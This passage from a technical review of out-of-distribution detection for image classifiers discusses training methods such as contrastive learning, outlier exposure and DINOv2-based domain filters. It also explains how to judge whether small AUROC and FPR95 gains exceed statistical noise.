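$$\Lambda(h) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(h)}{p_{\text{out}}(h)}.$$

No score computed from $h$ separates the two groups better than $\Lambda$, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. To see why, let $A^*$ be the region where $\Lambda(h) \ge t$, with $t$ chosen so that $A^*$ contains 95% of ID images, and let $A$ be any other region that contains 95% of them. Changing $A^*$ into $A$ removes some features and adds others that hold the same share of ID images. The removed features hold at most $1/t$ OOD images per ID image, because $\Lambda \ge t$ there, while the added features hold more than $1/t$, because $\Lambda < t$ there. The exchange therefore cannot lower FPR95. The same argument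 works at every other threshold, so $\Lambda$ also has the highest possible AUROC.

Suppose a network maps every image to one of three points. Of the ID images, 60% land on a "truck" point and 40% on a "dog" point. Of the OOD images, 10% land on the truck point, 30% on the dog point (they are foxes) and 60% on the third point. The ID-to-OOD likelihood ratios at these points are 6, 1.33 and 0, and ranking images by them gives an AUROC of $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.75$, or 87%. No score computed from these features can do better, because the dogs and foxes have identical features and so get the same score. If retraining moved the foxes to a fourth point, the highest possible AUROC would rise to 97%.

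The limit applies to everything computed from the last-layer features, including logits, softmax probabilities and neighbour distances. A detector that uses an earlier layer, as Catalyst does, has its own limit, which is at least as high.

Existing detectors may be well below the limit set by a classifier's features, because they don't know $p_{\text{out}}$. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) splits each feature vector into its main directions and the remainder, computes a KNN score in each part, and adds the two scores after putting them on the same scale. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, this raised KNN's average AUROC over seven far-OOD sets from 94.7% to 96.6% without any new information. So the near-OOD plateau at 90.6% isn't necessarily the limit of those features.

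The best detection possible from the pixels is at least as good as the best possible from the features, because the features are a function of the pixels. Retraining the network or adding a second one gives a different function of the same pixels. Outlier images can help by changing the features or by giving the detector information about $p_{\text{out}}$.

### Contrastive training and prototypes

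Ordinary training only requires that the output layer can tell the classes apart. Supervised contrastive learning trains the features directly, pulling those of same-class images together and pushing those of different classes apart. KNN+ applies the KNN score to a network trained this way. Prototype methods give each class one or more reference points, called prototypes, in feature space. CIDER, for instance, pulls each image's features towards the prototype of its class and increases the angles between prototypes.

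Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared such methods on a WideResNet with five test sets from the older suite:

| Method | What it adds | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Nothing | 92.85 | 35.69 | 80.44 | 62.75 |
| KNN | Nothing | 91.97 | 40.57 | 75.13 | 76.83 |
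| CIDER | Prototypes | 96.16 | 21.36 | 83.19 | 52.08 |
| KNN+ | Contrastive training | 97.32 | 12.97 | 87.55 | 45.20 |
| Outlier exposure (OE) | Outlier images | 99.02 | 3.36 | 92.21 | 37.77 |
| OE with feature losses | Outlier images | 98.93 | 2.49 | 94.00 | 29.47 |

KNN and KNN+ use the same score, so the difference between them comes from training. KNN+ gains 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 on CIFAR-100. In $d'$, the gain is roughly 0.7 on both, which is larger than any gain from the filters on fixed features. The comparison is approximate because Wu and colleagues took the KNN+ results from an earlier paper.

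Changes to training help less on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, where the best training method that uses no outlier images scores only two points above the plateau for post-hoc methods. These training methods require full retraining, so they can't help with a classifier that is already in use.

### Controlling collapse

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tried to increase collapse near a network's output and reduce it in the main network. Tight classes should help detection, while varied features should help in reusing the network for new classes. To increase collapse, they inserted a two-layer projector between the main network and the output layer, fixed its weights in the evenly spread arrangement of collapsed class means, and scaled its output to length one. To reduce collapse in the main network, they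 added a penalty that pushed each image's features away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, which prevents classes from shrinking to a point.

The experiments used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the energy score on eight OOD sets. Average FPR95 fell from 94.92% to 65.10% for a VGG-17 and from 97.40% to 69.70% for a ResNet-18, while classification error rose by less than one point. The paper reports no CIFAR-10 results. Its baselines were also unusually weak, since random scores would have an FPR95 of 95%, so much of the gain may come from repairing a detector that did not work.

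Collapse also explains less of the gain than the title suggests. Across the layers of the VGG-17, more collapsed layers detected better, with a correlation of 0.77, but deeper layers differ from earlier ones in many other ways. The projector variants are a closer comparison. The variant with the best detection had an NC1 of 0.393 (lower means more collapsed). Two variants with lower NC1, 0.320 and 0.375, had worse FPR95, at 69.73% and 87.37%. Two with higher NC1, 0.498 and 0.579, had FPR95 of 74.00% and 68.93%. For a small vision transformer, the full method improved detection by seven points even though NC1 rose from 2.467 to 2.748.

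### A high-frequency input channel

Cheng and colleagues' method, EIHF, changes the input instead. It converts the image to a brightness map, subtracts a blurred copy and takes the absolute value. The result is near zero in flat areas and large at edges and in fine textures. EIHF appends this map to the three colour channels as a fourth channel, and doesn't change the training loss or how the detection score is computed.

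The motivation came from a test by Cheng and colleagues of which details separate ID from OOD images. They filtered images to keep only one range of spatial frequencies, passed them through trained networks, and measured how far apart the ID and OOD features were. Fine structure separated them more than coarse structure did. The network could compute everything in the fourth channel from the colours, so any gain must come from the network keeping information during training that it would otherwise have discarded.

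The fairest baseline is PALM, a prototype method, because EIHF uses the same training procedure and the same kind of score. On CIFAR-10, EIHF raised AUROC from 97.57% to 97.97% and lowered FPR95 from 14.96% to 9.64%. On CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC from 92.47% to 93.42% and lowered FPR95 from 33.41% to 25.73%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on CIFAR-10 to saturation. This is consistent with the normal model, in which $d'$ rises by about 0.1 on both datasets.

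Even EIHF's AUROC gain over PALM on CIFAR-100 is doubtful, since over three training runs EIHF averaged 93.08% and PALM 93.02%. EIHF still had a lower (better) FPR95, at 26.42% against 31.34%, although PALM's FPR95 had a standard deviation of 3.88 points across runs.

To check what the fourth channel needs to contain, Cheng and colleagues filled it with other things and trained on CIFAR-100 again:

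| Fourth channel | Within-class variance | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PALM) | 0.434 | 92.47 | 33.41 |
| Zeros | 0.348 | 84.82 | 54.02 |
| High frequencies, shuffled | 0.394 | 90.02 | 39.54 |
| High frequencies (EIHF) | 0.424 | 93.42 | 25.73 |

The network with the most compact classes was the worst detector, as in the CenterLoss study, but the drop is strangely large. A channel of zeros adds nothing to the first layer's output, so this network should behave like PALM, whose own runs varied by only about one point of AUROC. Something else must have differed in that run. The result still shows that a network with compact classes can detect badly, but not that compactness was the cause.

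A channel with low frequencies reached 92.58% and an FPR95 of 28.03%, close to EIHF's results. These differences are small, so the evidence that high frequencies in particular matter is weak.

The extra channel can also worsen detection. On ImageNet-100, EIHF raised AUROC on Textures from 96.16% to 99.58% but lowered it on Places, a set of scenes, from 91.95% to 89.23%. Edges and textures presumably help less in recognising an unfamiliar scene made of familiar materials.

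### Showing the network outliers

For each outlier $x$ in the training data, outlier exposure adds the loss

$$L_{\text{OE}}(x) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c(x),$$

which is lowest when all classes get the same probability. With ten classes, the minimum is 2.3. If the network gives 99% to one class and splits the rest evenly, the loss is 6.1. The network therefore learns to be unsure about outliers, and ideally about other unfamiliar images too.

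Wu and colleagues took 300,000 outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets, so the outliers match the in-distribution images in size and style. Few practical applications will have outliers that match this closely.

OE acts only on the outputs, so Wu and colleagues added two losses that act on features. The separation loss is the average absolute cosine between an outlier's feature vector $z$ and the weight vectors of the classes:

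$$L_{\text{Sep}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \left| z^\top w_c \right|,$$

with all vectors scaled to length one. It is zero when the outlier is perpendicular to every class direction. The clustering loss, $-z^\top w_y$, pulls each ID image towards the weight vector of its own class $y$. In terms of the proximity score's geometry, ID images move towards the class directions and outliers move into the dimensions that the classes don't use.

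The new losses worked on unfamiliar images as well as on the training outliers. In an ordinary network, the average cosine between a feature and the weight vector of its predicted class was 0.69 for ID images and 0.47 for OOD test images. After training with the new losses, it was 0.75 for ID images and almost exactly zero for OOD test images. But the method needs spare feature dimensions. On a CIFAR-100 network with only 64 feature dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, it raised AUROC by just 0.05 points over OE.

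On CIFAR-100 with the standard WideResNet, the two losses raised AUROC from 92.21% to 94.00%. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell slightly from 99.02% to 98.93%, while FPR95 improved from 3.36% to 2.49%. The same gain in $d'$ as on CIFAR-100 would have raised CIFAR-10's AUROC to about 99.3%, so the compressed scale near 100% can't explain why it didn't rise. But CIFAR-10 doesn't always gain less than CIFAR-100. On a ResNet-18, the losses raised AUROC by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, from 97.35%, and by only 0.7 on CIFAR-100.

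The clustering loss alone lowered AUROC by 0.06 points on CIFAR-10 and by one point on CIFAR-100. It helped on CIFAR-100 only when combined with the separation loss. Tighter classes seem to help once something else keeps OOD images away from them.

### Choosing better outliers

When hundreds of thousands of outliers are available, selecting the most informative ones may help. Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024) tested this together with a gradient penalty in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They start with energy training, which uses outliers to push the energy scores of ID and OOD images apart. For images that already have a suitable score, they add a penalty on the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so that small changes to the image change its score less.

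Their sampling method sorts the outliers in each batch into as many clusters as there are ID images. From every cluster it takes the outlier that looks most familiar to the network and the one that looks least familiar. The clusters ensure variety, since simply taking the hardest outliers could fill the batch with near-duplicates. On a DenseNet, averaged over six far-OOD sets, the results were:

| Training | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
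|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy training | 97.43 | 11.26 | 83.86 | 64.37 |
| With gradient penalty | 98.12 | 7.93 | 87.35 | 56.29 |
| With gradient penalty and sampling | 97.54 | 11.27 | 93.38 | 30.55 |

Sampling improved detection by six points on CIFAR-100 but worsened it by 0.6 on CIFAR-10. Sharifi and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so simple that the network can learn what it needs from all the outliers without sampling. A performance ceiling could explain a small gain but not a loss. Some of the change on either dataset may come from another difference in training, since the version without sampling was fine-tuned from an existing classifier for 20 epochs, while the version with sampling was trained from scratch for 60.

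Results on CIFAR-10 are quite different for the near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. With a ResNet, energy training averaged 90.05% on these sets, the gradient penalty with sampling reached 94.28%, and DOS, which also samples outliers by cluster, reached 94.77%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of sampling, but both methods use it and gained more than four points. The finding that better sampling doesn't help on CIFAR-10 may therefore hold only for easy test sets, where plain energy training already does well.

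Outlier training can be expensive in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Sharifi and colleagues measured these values:

| Training | Accuracy, WideResNet | Accuracy, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 94.84 | 94.03 |
| Energy training | 88.15 | 91.82 |
| With gradient penalty | 89.55 | 92.14 |
| With gradient penalty and sampling | 83.06 | 89.89 |
| DOS | 78.90 | 87.06 |

With sampling, the WideResNet makes more than three times as many mistakes as the ordinary classifier. A user who cares about both classification and detection might reasonably prefer a weaker detector. This loss of accuracy is not inevitable. On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues' method had an accuracy of 76.10%, compared with 76.04% for OE, but there they only fine-tuned an existing network for five epochs.

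The training schedule can matter more than the choice of method. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, Outlier Exposure (OE) reached an FPR95 of 3.36% for Wu and colleagues but 21.12% for Sharifi and colleagues, on mostly the same test sets. Wu and colleagues note that the settings recommended in the original OE paper did much worse than their own. The outliers may also contribute to the gap, because Sharifi and colleagues used a different set of 300,000 images after the Tiny Images collection was withdrawn.

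Training images can also supply outliers. In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) apply the network's output layer separately to each position in the feature grid, before the network averages the grid. On CIFAR-10, they treat a position as background if it gives the correct class a probability below 10%. They then fine-tune the network to shorten the feature vectors at those positions, reasoning that unfamiliar images often have similar backgrounds, such as branches or sky. Feature length carried almost no information on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and this training is a way to add some. It needs no outlier dataset, but it can only teach the network about things that appear behind the training objects.

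### Pretrained models and what they have already seen

A large pretrained model has learned from far more varied images than CIFAR-10 contains, so it may keep distinctions that classifying CIFAR-10 doesn't require. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) found that the features of pretrained transformers were a strong starting point for OOD detection, but that fine-tuning could reduce the advantage.

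A general-purpose model improves detection on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 but does not solve the test. The best of the recent CLIP detectors reaches 92.34%, 2.6 points above KNN on an ordinary classifier. Sharifi and colleagues' method (93.23%) and DOS (93.38%), which train on outliers, score about one point higher.

CLIP's training data almost certainly included foxes, apples and most other CIFAR-100 objects. These objects still count as OOD, but a score on them measures how well a model rejects familiar objects from other classes, not how it handles unfamiliar ones. In that respect, pretraining resembles outlier exposure with an enormous set of outliers. Whether this is a problem depends on the use, because a detector for everyday photographs will mostly encounter objects that pretraining covered, while one for rare diseases may not.

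Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, tried to test this with medical images. They used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a broad collection of unlabeled images, with its weights unchanged. The ID images were microscope images of colon tissue and the OOD images were chest X-rays, on the assumption that DINOv2 had seen neither kind. A KNN score on its features had an FPR@95 of 0.1%, which is the share of ID images wrongly flagged, as in OpenOOD v1.5. They conclude that the model does more than recall images from its training.

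The test is too easy to settle the question, because detecting chest X-rays hardly requires a large pretrained model. An ordinary classifier trained on the colon images and scored with MSP has an FPR@95 of 3.3% on the X-rays. The same classifier has an FPR@95 of 66.9% on CIFAR-100 images, which also look nothing like tissue.

Unfamiliar classes within one kind of image are a harder test. Yang and colleagues withheld about a third of the classes in each of ten datasets, including tissue images, satellite images, food photographs and yoga poses, and used them as OOD. Frozen DINOv2 features averaged an FPR@95 of 79.7% on these classes, compared with 0.9% on images of a completely different kind. The rate was 80.0% even for food, which a broad image collection surely contains. So a model may fail to detect the withheld classes even if its pretraining images included them. A KNN score doesn't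 take into account which differences between foods matter for the classifier's labels.

### What training on one domain discards

Many of the ordinary classifiers in those experiments had the opposite weakness and were poor at rejecting images of a completely different kind, including handwritten digits. Yang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about datasets whose images all come from one domain, such as tissue slides.

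The theorem splits an image $x$ into class features $x_y$, which determine its label, and domain features $x_d$, which show what kind of image it is. It assumes that the two are independent and that every training image comes from the same domain. It also assumes that training finds a representation $z$ that keeps everything needed for the label $y$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y),$$

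where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term penalises keeping information about the image and the second rewards information about the label. Under these assumptions, $I(x_d; z) = 0$. The representation contains nothing about the domain, which Yang and colleagues call domain feature collapse.

A short argument shows why. By the chain rule for mutual information,

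$$I(x; z) = I(x_y; z) + I(x_d; z \mid x_y).$$

Within the training domain, $x_d$ is irrelevant to the label. We can therefore replace $z$ with a version that depends on $x_y$ in the same way but does not depend on $x_d$. This leaves $I(z; y)$ unchanged and removes the second term above, so the loss falls unless that term was already zero. Since $x_d$ and $x_y$ are independent, $I(x_d; z)$ can't be larger than that term.

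Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real training doesn't minimise this loss exactly, so they expect partial collapse in practice. If the mutual information refers to the training images, as it must for training to act on it, the theorem also doesn't determine where the network places images from other domains. A network could ignore small variations among tissue slides and still map a handwritten digit to unusual features.

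The experiments support partial collapse at most. With colon images as ID, MSP has an average FPR@95 of 53.0% over eight out-of-domain sets, compared with 12.5% for the Mahalanobis score and 13.2% for KNN on the same network. Most of the information that MSP misses is therefore still in the features. As with the likelihood-ratio limit, a bad score doesn't show that the features are bad. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results only give a lower bound on $I(x_d; z)$.

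Their comparison of two versions of DINOv2 is more convincing. With KNN as the score for both, the frozen model had an FPR@95 of 0.9% on out-of-domain images and 79.7% on withheld classes. Ordinary fine-tuning on each dataset raised the first figure to 25.4% and lowered the second to 61.9%. Both versions have the same architecture and initial weights, so the fine-tuning must have made the features better for telling classes apart and worse for recognising a foreign domain.

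### Adding a second representation

Since each kind of network is good at what the other does badly, Yang and colleagues use both. Their domain filter has two stages:

1. Compute the distance from the image's frozen DINOv2 features to its 50th nearest neighbour among the training images. If it exceeds a threshold that 99% of training images pass, flag the image as OOD.
2. Score the remaining images with an ordinary detector on the classifier's own features.

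These are the average FPR@95 values for a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ten datasets:

| Detector | Withheld classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| KNN on frozen DINOv2 only | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| KNN | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| KNN with domain filter | 64.3 | 2.5 |
| ReAct | 71.9 | 47.7 |
| ReAct with domain filter | 72.3 | 4.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Mahalanobis with domain filter | 60.0 | 11.8 |

The filter removes most out-of-domain errors for KNN and ReAct and leaves the results on withheld classes almost unchanged. The small gain for Mahalanobis is puzzling, because the choice of second detector should hardly matter if the filter flags nearly every out-of-domain image. Perhaps some in-distribution images have such large Mahalanobis distances that they rank as more unfamiliar than the flagged images.

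The filter can fail when a dataset contains odd images. An eleventh dataset, of rocks, includes a marble countertop, and such images raise the threshold so far that many foreign images pass. With KNN as the second stage, FPR@95 was 52.5%, and it fell to 27.9% when the threshold let 98% of training images pass instead of 99%.

ReAct is itself a filter, but it works on the classifier's own activations. On the colon dataset, it lowers the energy score's out-of-domain FPR@95 from 70.7% to 61.2%, and the domain filter then lowers it to 0.7%. If the classifier gives a digit and a tissue slide the same features $h$, clipping or projecting $h$ will change both in the same way. The DINOv2 features $u$ can still differ. A detector that sees both can use the ratio

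$$\Lambda(h, u) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(h, u)}{p_{\text{out}}(h, u)},$$

whose limit is at least as high as that of $\Lambda(h)$, because a detector is free to ignore $u$. A second network only helps, of course, if it separates images that the first one confuses.

That condition suggests a modest benefit for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues (2026) classify it as a multi-domain dataset, since its animals and vehicles appear in varied settings and clues about the domain are mixed up with the classes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it. A domain filter could still catch house numbers and digits, but detection scores on those are already high. CIFAR-100 images come from the same source as CIFAR-10 and should mostly pass the filter, as withheld classes did in the experiments. Raising the near-OOD plateau would require a second representation that separates foxes from dogs.

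The domain filter also requires running a second network on every image. The 2026 paper avoids this by using DINOv2 only during training. For each training image, Yang and colleagues take the DINOv2 features, remove the directions in which the class means differ, and train the classifier to predict both the label and the remaining features. Averaged over eight single-domain datasets, this lowered the Mahalanobis score's FPR@95 for a ResNet-50 from 25.55% to 13.94% on other domains and from 70.12% to 59.07% on withheld classes. Frozen DINOv2 features reach 1.09% on other domains, so the classifier gains only part of DINOv2's ability to detect them. When the classifier was itself a fine-tuned DINOv2, FPR@95 on other domains fell only from 22.30% to 21.46%.

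## How to tell a small gain from noise

A reported gain in AUROC can come from a better detector or from chance. The sources of chance are the test images, the random seed of the classifier's training run, the choice of OOD datasets, and reporting the best of many variants. Each source needs its own remedy. For example, extra training runs don't reduce the error from the test images. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, the error from the test images and the error from the seed are each often between 0.2 and 0.5 points, as large as many published gains.

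### The finite test set

Hanley and McNeil published the usual formula for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982. For an AUROC of $A$,

$$\text{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_{\text{ID}}-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_{\text{OOD}}-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_{\text{ID}}\, n_{\text{OOD}}}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random ID images both score higher than the same OOD image, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one ID image scores higher than two random OOD images. These terms are needed because pairs that share an image are not independent. Hanley and McNeil approximate them from the AUROC alone:

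$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Take 9,000 ID images, 9,000 OOD images and an AUROC of 90%. Then $Q_1 - A^2$ is 0.0082 and $Q_2 - A^2$ is 0.0426, so

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 8{,}999 \times (0.0082 + 0.0426)}{81{,}000{,}000}} = 0.0024,$$

or 0.24 points. If the 81 million pairs were independent, the error would be only 0.003 points. At an AUROC of 99%, the formula gives 0.07 points. The 95% intervals are therefore about ±0.5 points at 90% and ±0.15 at 99%.

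These set sizes are close to OpenOOD's. Zhang and colleagues test on 9,000 CIFAR-10 images, after holding out 1,000 for validation. They remove 1,203 overlapping images from TinyImageNet's 10,000 and hold out another 1,000, which leaves about 7,800. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images. The standard error at 90% is still 0.24 points with either number of OOD images.

### Two detectors on the same images

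Papers usually score both detectors on the same images, and an image that is hard for one detector tends to be hard for the other, so much of the error cancels in the difference between their scores. If each AUROC estimate has a standard error of 0.24 points and the correlation between the two estimates is $r$, the standard error of the difference is $0.24\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. That is 0.34 points if the estimates are independent, 0.15 for $r = 0.8$, and 0.08 for $r = 0.95$. A gain of 0.3 points would be indistinguishable from noise in the first case, but about two standard errors in the second and four in the third.

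A paired test estimates this correlation from the scores. The DeLong test, from 1988, gives each ID image a value $v_i$, the share of OOD images that it outscores, and each OOD image a value $w_j$, the share of ID images that outscore it. The average of the $v_i$ is the AUROC, and so is the average of the $w_j$. For detectors $a$ and $b$, the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(\hat A_a - \hat A_b) \approx \frac{\text{Var}_i(v_i^a - v_i^b)}{n_{\text{ID}}} + \frac{\text{Var}_j(w_j^a - w_j^b)}{n_{\text{OOD}}}.$$

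Dividing the difference in AUROC by the square root of this variance gives a $z$ score.

The paired bootstrap gives a similar answer. It resamples the images with replacement, keeps both detectors' scores for every image drawn, recomputes the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses DeLong for AUROC and the bootstrap for metrics that DeLong doesn't cover. For OOD detection, the bootstrap can also be used for FPR95 and for averages over several OOD sets that share the same ID images.

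Both tests hold the classifier fixed, so a significant result means that detector $a$ would probably also beat detector $b$ on new images from the same sources with the same trained network. It does not show whether $a$ would win with a different trained network. The bootstrap intervals in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), an OOD detection paper, have the same limitation because they come from resampling the test images 10,000 times. In an experiment on fine-tuning language models, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between training runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar implied.

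### Retraining the classifier

In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed, which typically determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. The standard deviation across runs was about 0.3 points for accuracy but 14.9 points for the AUROC of KNN on SVHN, where the best and worst runs differed by 50 points. KNN ranked first among seven detectors with some seeds and last with others. With 10,000 in-distribution and 10,000 out-of-distribution images, many of these contradictory rankings would probably have been significant in a paired test.

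The table compares their results with the spread that Zhang and colleagues report over three training runs of OpenOOD's ResNet-18. Each entry is the mean AUROC and its standard deviation.

| Detector | Szyc and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Szyc and colleagues, SVHN | Zhang and colleagues, near-OOD | Zhang and colleagues, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.87 ± 0.42 | 85.77 ± 1.09 | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 |
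| Energy | 87.77 ± 0.42 | 84.27 ± 1.52 | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 91.21 ± 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.94 ± 6.84 | 78.30 ± 6.29 | 84.20 ± 2.40 | 89.72 ± 1.36 |
| KNN | 64.27 ± 7.68 | 76.84 ± 14.89 | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 92.96 ± 0.14 |

For MSP and energy, the two studies roughly agree that changing the seed moves scores on near-OOD images by a quarter to half a point. For KNN, their estimates differ by a factor of almost 40. Szyc and colleagues attribute the instability of feature-based scores to their network's roughly 2,000 feature dimensions, which is a lot for 5,000 training images per class. OpenOOD's ResNet-18 has 512. Szyc and colleagues' KNN scores are also oddly low. When they tried three other ResNet implementations, KNN reached 86% to 89% on CIFAR-100, far above the 64% here. Their 50-point range is probably not typical, but it is a good reason to check one's own network.

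Zhang and colleagues' standard deviations are rough, because each comes from only three runs. If results are normally distributed across runs, a measured standard deviation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from 0.10 to 1.3. They report no standard deviations for ImageNet-1K, because they evaluate most detectors there on a single pretrained network.

Later work on other detectors mostly finds spreads of half a point to a point on CIFAR-10. *GradPCA* (2025) trained ten VGG16 networks with nearly identical accuracy, and its detector's AUROC varied across them by about three points. Ten normal draws span about three standard deviations on average, so the standard deviation is about one point. *VOLTA* (2026) reports 80.23 ± 0.82 over three seeds for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. *DUO* (2026), a detector based on diffusion models, averages 91.13 ± 0.44 over five seeds with CIFAR-10 as ID and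 68.04 ± 1.72 with CIFAR-100 as ID.

Some detectors have a random component of their own. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) ran its detector with five seeds on each of OpenOOD's three CIFAR-10 classifiers and concluded that the detector's seed mattered much less than the classifier's. Rerunning the detector on a single classifier would therefore miss most of the variation.

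Changing the random seed often shifts the results of related detectors together, and when it does, pairing the results by run helps here too. In Szyc and colleagues' ten runs, energy averaged 87.77% on CIFAR-100 images and the largest logit, used as a score, averaged 87.74%. The difference of 0.03 points is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.42, yet energy ranked higher in all ten runs. If the two scores were equally good, one of them would rank higher in all ten runs only 0.2% of the time. So the gain is real on this network, but too small to matter.

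Wu and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 outlier-training experiment five times. OE averaged an AUROC of 99.07%, compared with 98.92% when they added their two feature losses. The variances they report give standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.06 points, so the standard error of the difference is 0.03 points, and the drop of 0.15 points is about five standard errors. Over the same runs, FPR95 improved from 3.22% to 2.49%, which is also far beyond the spread. The feature losses therefore seem to worsen AUROC and improve FPR95. However, Wu and colleagues start fine-tuning from a half-trained network. If all five runs used the same one, the spread doesn't include the randomness of the earlier training.

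### Why FPR95 is noisier than AUROC

AUROC averages over all pairs of images, while FPR95 depends on the score distributions around one threshold. Its sampling variance has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{FPR95}) \approx \frac{F(1-F)}{n_{\text{OOD}}} + \left(\frac{f_{\text{OOD}}(\tau)}{f_{\text{ID}}(\tau)}\right)^2 \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{n_{\text{ID}}}$$

Here $F$ is the true FPR95, and $f_{\text{ID}}(\tau)$ and $f_{\text{OOD}}(\tau)$ are the densities of the ID and OOD scores at the threshold. The first part is the usual sampling error of a percentage, and the second is the error from estimating the threshold.

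About 450 of the 9,000 ID images score below the threshold, and in a new sample the number below it would vary by about 21, or 0.23% of the total. Under the normal model at an AUROC of 90%, OOD scores are 3.8 times as dense as ID scores there, so moving the threshold past 0.23% of the ID images also moves it past about 0.9% of the OOD images. The ordinary error is 0.5 points, and the two combine to a standard error of 1.0 point, four times that of AUROC.

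FPR95 changes more than AUROC when a detector improves, so part of its larger noise is only a difference in scale. In units of $d'$, the standard errors are 0.026 for FPR95 and 0.019 for AUROC, so a gain near the plateau looks bigger in FPR95 but is slightly harder to distinguish from noise. Some detectors, such as energy on CIFAR-10, give a minority of ID images very low scores. The ID scores can then be sparse around the threshold, which makes FPR95 even noisier.

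Szyc and colleagues also report the share of OOD images rejected at the same threshold, which is 100% minus FPR95. For MSP on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, that share varied by 1.52 points over ten seeds, and AUROC varied by 0.42. When they kept one network and its ID images fixed and redrew 10,000 OOD images 100 times, the share varied by 0.41 points and AUROC by 0.13. The first part of the formula also gives 0.41 for the share, after correcting for drawing a fifth of a pool of 50,000 images.

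KNN is an exception in their experiment, since its FPR95 varied by 3.2 points across seeds and its AUROC by 7.7. But its average FPR95 was 89%, close to the 95% that random scores would give, so it had little room to rise in bad runs.

### The choice of OOD data and the best of many variants

A benchmark's OOD datasets are a small sample of everything a classifier might encounter. FOLD and KNN have the same near-OOD average on CIFAR-10, but either could come out ahead if the benchmark contained only one of the two near-OOD sets. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how much such choices matter on ImageNet. They ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained with different recipes, and grouped eight OOD sets into four categories. The category accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC. The interaction between network and detector accounted for another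 21%, so the ranking of the detectors depended heavily on the training recipe.

More seeds or images can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of OOD data. That requires testing on more datasets, with rank tests to combine the results, or at least on different groups of classes. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of cross-validation that splits the ID images at random within each class but assigns OOD images to folds by whole classes, so a detector that trains on outliers is never tested on the OOD classes it trained on. The scheme recovered nearly all the significant differences between detectors that a more extensive reference experiment had found.

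Reporting only the best of several variants adds an upward bias on top of the random error. If the variants are equally good and their measured scores vary independently with the same standard deviation, the best score of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. For ten variants the figure is 1.54, and for fifty it is 2.25. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, trying ten useless variants and reporting the best produces an apparent gain of about 0.3 points on average.

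Wu and colleagues' sensitivity test shows that the choice of loss weights can decide whether a method beats OE. They tried 16 combinations of weights for their two losses on CIFAR-10 and scored each on the five test sets. The AUROC ranged from 98.24% to 99.13%, and five combinations scored above OE's 99.02%. Their headline result, with both weights set to one, is 98.93%. Choosing the weights by their test scores would have let them report a gain of 0.11 points over OE instead of a loss of 0.09.

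The same bias arises when researchers use test labels to decide when to stop training. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in graphs, every detector gained at least 2 points this way with every seed. For two of the detectors, the entire gain disappeared when the checkpoint was chosen using a different seed. Choosing the best seed is no safer. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), Jordan found in 2023 that networks whose seeds did well on one test set did no better on average on a second one. That result concerns accuracy, and a seed that produces unusually good features for detection might keep its advantage on new images, but the advantage would still come from one trained network rather than from the detector.

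### The saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a number for how far a benchmark has lost its ability to separate the best systems. They applied it to 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$.
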